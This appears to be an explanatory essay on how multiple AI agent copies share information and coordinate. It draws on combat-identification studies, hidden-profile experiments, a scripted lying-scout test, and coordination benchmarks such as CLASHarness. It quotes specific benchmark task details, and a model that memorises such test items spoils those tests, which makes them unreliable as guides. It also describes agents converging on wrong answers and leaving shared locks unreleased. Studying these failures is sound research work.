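*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) reports a controlled test in which twenty-four people watched figures walk past in a simple computer simulation and tried to shoot only the enemies. They did so without help, with a rifle light that identified friends, and with a map of friendly positions. Both aids significantly reduced the shooting of friends and increased hits on enemies, and they worked about equally well.

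In a second experiment with 24 people, the map lagged by ten seconds. Participants still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but they also shot significantly more friends. Telling them about the lag made no difference, but the block with the warning always came second, so they may already have noticed the lag.

An out-of-date map can show empty ground where a friend is now standing. A person walks about 14 metres in ten seconds. Users of the 2003 system complained that other units' positions took several minutes to update, and a vehicle at 40 km/h covers 2 km in three minutes.

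A study by another Canadian team, *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* (Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 2019), found no such harm. In it, 36 people led a simulated unit to find and support another force, and they did no worse with an inaccurate map. The likely reason is that a rough position is good enough for finding a group of friendly soldiers but not for deciding whether to shoot one person. Similarly, the British parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* accepts that tracking may improve soldiers' awareness but warns that the time lag limits its use for identifying targets.

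A list of running copies has the same limits. A list that is a minute old can still help a copy decide which task to take, but a process missing from it may have started since the last update.

People can also be wrong about what a display covers. In June 2014 an American B-1B bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier. Air Force Times (2014) reports that leaders on the ground had confused friendly and enemy locations and wrongly believed that the bomber's targeting system could identify friendly ones. A monitoring page for copies should therefore list the machines and accounts it leaves out.

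### Facts that only one member knows

A group may have a working channel and still not use it to share the facts it needs. Psychologists test for this with a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts everyone knows point to a wrong answer, and the facts that point to the right one are split among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of studies with people, which found that groups talked much more about facts all members knew than about facts only one knew. These groups also found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

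Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave language models problems in which agents hold different facts. In one, four agents choose where to go in an emergency. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town. That leaves North Hill, which can still be reached by a driveway.

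The researchers tried three of these problems on people and on GPT-4.1:

| Correct answers | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts split, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts split, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All facts given to everyone | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Across 65 problems and 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. The agents could use a fact once another agent mentioned it, but they didn't try to find out what the others might know. Larger groups did worse. A simple structured communication procedure improved the results substantially.

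Anthropic ran a similar test with newer models in August 2026, with 400 episodes per model. In each episode, a group of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which property to buy, and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

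After discussion, the weaker groups chose correctly between two options less often than they would have by tossing a coin. The copies had the same task and no reason to compete, so conflicting orders can't explain the result. They agreed on the wrong choice without conflict, and if they had been running a real system, they would have carried it out together.

### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic also tested the opposite weakness, believing too much. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from reports that Anthropic had scripted for four scouts. The reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could notice that one scout's reports contradicted the others'.

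Mythos 5 stayed close to 85 per cent accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally behaved more like an ideal listener, which ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it.

More trust would help in the hidden-profile test and hurt in this one. Suppose the facts everyone knows favour option A by 3 to 1. One copy then reports a fact that, if true, favours option B by 9 to 1. A listener who fully believes the report multiplies the two and gets odds of 9 to 3 for B, or 75 per cent. Now let *t* be the probability the listener gives to the report being sound, and suppose an unsound report is equally likely to point either way. The report then favours B by a factor of

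(0.5 + 0.4*t*) / (0.5 − 0.4*t*).

This is greater than 3 only if *t* is above 0.625. In a hidden profile, the lone report is true, so a listener with *t* = 0.5 wrongly stays with A, and raising *t* to 0.8 corrects the mistake. If the report comes from the lying scout, the same increase makes the listener switch from the right answer to the wrong one, so no single value of *t* gives the right answer in both cases.

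A copy that receives reports needs a separate reliability estimate for each source, based on how often that source has been right. Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. An operator can provide the missing memory by recording which reports turned out to be false. For copies of one model, this record should track the source of the data as well as the copy, because a copy that reads a broken sensor will mislead the others without lying, and a replacement that reads the same sensor will too.

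### Stale reports and unfinished steps

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 tasks in which other agents give outdated or contradictory reports, or compete for files and permissions. In one task, an old cache shows an expense claim of 850.00 euros, while a scan of the receipt, made four minutes later, shows 725.46. The old figure appears 14 times in the text available to the agent and the correct one appears only in the image, so an agent that chose the figure mentioned most often would be wrong.

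The best of 15 models in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, passed 28.7 per cent of the tasks. Passing a task meant satisfying every required check, typically five. GPT-6 Astra satisfied about two thirds of the individual checks, so its low pass rate doesn't mean that it usually believed the wrong report. All the models did badly at closing steps, such as releasing a shared lock or handing over a task, and even the best failed more than 58 per cent of them. An agent can therefore settle a disagreement correctly and still leave a lock that blocks everyone else, unless the lock is a lease that expires.

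Acting on a contradiction also seemed harder than investigating it. In one comparison, models passed 28.1 per cent of the tasks that only required investigation, but 11.0 per cent of those that also required them to fix the system. The comparison used 20 scenarios, and the difference was just short of statistical significance after an adjustment for control tasks (*p* = 0.052).

These peers were logs and transcripts rather than live copies, so the agent couldn't question them and they couldn't react to what it did. The agent was also told that the reports conflicted, which a working copy would have to notice. The 20-step limit lowered some models' pass rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 12.8 to 30.7 per cent when it had 60 steps. Because the benchmark has no versions of the tasks without a conflict, the pass rates don't show how much of the difficulty comes from conflict.

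### Whether it helps to know that a peer exists

In several of the worst conflicts, the copies didn't know about each other at first, so telling them seems like an easy remedy. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, using 155 pairs of programming requests. Each pair represents two developers who haven't consulted each other and who have separate agents. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other wants an option to sort it in descending order. Both agents may rewrite the same line in ways that work separately but not together, although every pair of requests could be satisfied by a single program.

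| Pairs in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests | Requests compete for the same code | Requests need a common interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents mostly discussed the right subjects, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

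The agents had different assignments as well as different information, and the single agent also had the advantage of making all the decisions itself, so the gap between 62 and 16 per cent overstates the effect of missing information alone. It makes sense that awareness did so little, because being aware of a peer doesn't include knowing what that peer is changing. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, a precise description of the other party's change raised the number of successful runs from 3 to 89 out of 108.

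Awareness might do more to prevent copies from attacking each other as intruders, but the study didn't test this because it measured only whether the finished code worked.

### What to share, and when

A message also has to arrive in time. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared three ways of coordinating agents, including no coordination, in nine scripted scenarios. Without coordination, there were 13 merge conflicts. Software that warned agents about each other's edits reduced this only to 12, because when agents worked simultaneously, the warnings came after the edits. A planner that scheduled the work beforehand prevented all the conflicts. However, planning is easier with scripted agents because the planner can know exactly what each will change.

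Talking about who will edit which lines isn't enough either. In Khatua and colleagues' study, messages between agents raised GPT-5's success rate after a plain merge from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent, but the advantage disappeared once software had resolved the overlapping edits. The messages had mostly done what software could do, and the agents still needed to agree on how the finished program should behave.

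In the shop, the copy at the web servers posts a notice before it changes the connection limit. That notice could include more than the new value: "Copy 3, 14:05. At 14:03, 400 requests were waiting for the database. I want to raise the connection limit from 100 to 200 and keep it there until 14:40. I will wait for copy 4 to confirm that there is enough memory."

Each part of the notice has a purpose:

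- **The intention** gives the other copy a chance to object before any damage occurs.
- **The claim on the setting** has an end time, like a lease.
- **The reason** is a measurement, which copy 4 can weigh against its own. "The limit is too low" would only invite the reply that it is too high.
- **The time of observation** lets copy 4 judge whether the queue may have cleared since.

Copy 3 also asks for the one fact that only copy 4 has. The agents in the hidden-profile tests rarely asked each other for facts that only one of them had. The exchange can't create common knowledge if messages may get lost, but it doesn't need to here, because a lost reply only delays the change.

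Sharing everything with every copy would make the copies more alike, so if a shared page lists a free task, they might all take it. They would also spend more of their time on messages. Copies can post observations on a page that any of them may consult, but software should let only one copy claim each task.

### When agreement is weak evidence

When copies share their conclusions and count votes, ten that agree may be little better than one, because they all have the same blind spots. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* makes this argument about AI systems in general. When people pass one model's answer to another for a second opinion, the second model tends to build on the first answer, and the result looks like independent confirmation. The article doesn't measure how often different systems make the same mistakes.

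Shared errors could make it much more likely that every copy is wrong. Suppose each copy misdiagnoses 10 per cent of faults. If the errors were independent, three copies would all be wrong about once in 1,000 faults. If half of the errors came from a blind spot in the weights that misleads every copy, all three would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, or 50 times as often. Using thirty copies would do no better, because the blind spot would still mislead all of them.

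Copies should still share observations, even though their shared judgement deserves distrust. A copy that reads the web servers' queue and another that reads the database's memory have two separate pieces of evidence, even though their weights are identical. Where copies look matters, as Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 software projects shows. A swarm of 45 Mythos Preview agents, which shared a forum and chose where to search, found 266 flaws. Separate agents of the same model, each assigned an area, found 21, including 9 that the swarm had missed. These counts don't measure how many flaws every copy overlooked.

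Copies can also agree because one is repeating another. Suppose copy A sees the long queue, which favours "too low" by 4 to 1, and posts that conclusion. Copy B has no evidence of its own and repeats it. If A treats this as independent confirmation, its odds rise to 16 to 1, and its confidence goes from 80 to 94 per cent without any new evidence. The United Nations University article suggests tagging text that comes from earlier AI output. Among copies, the tag could name the original observation, such as the queue reading at 14:03. Three copies citing that reading would then count as one piece of evidence, the same as a single copy citing a different reading.
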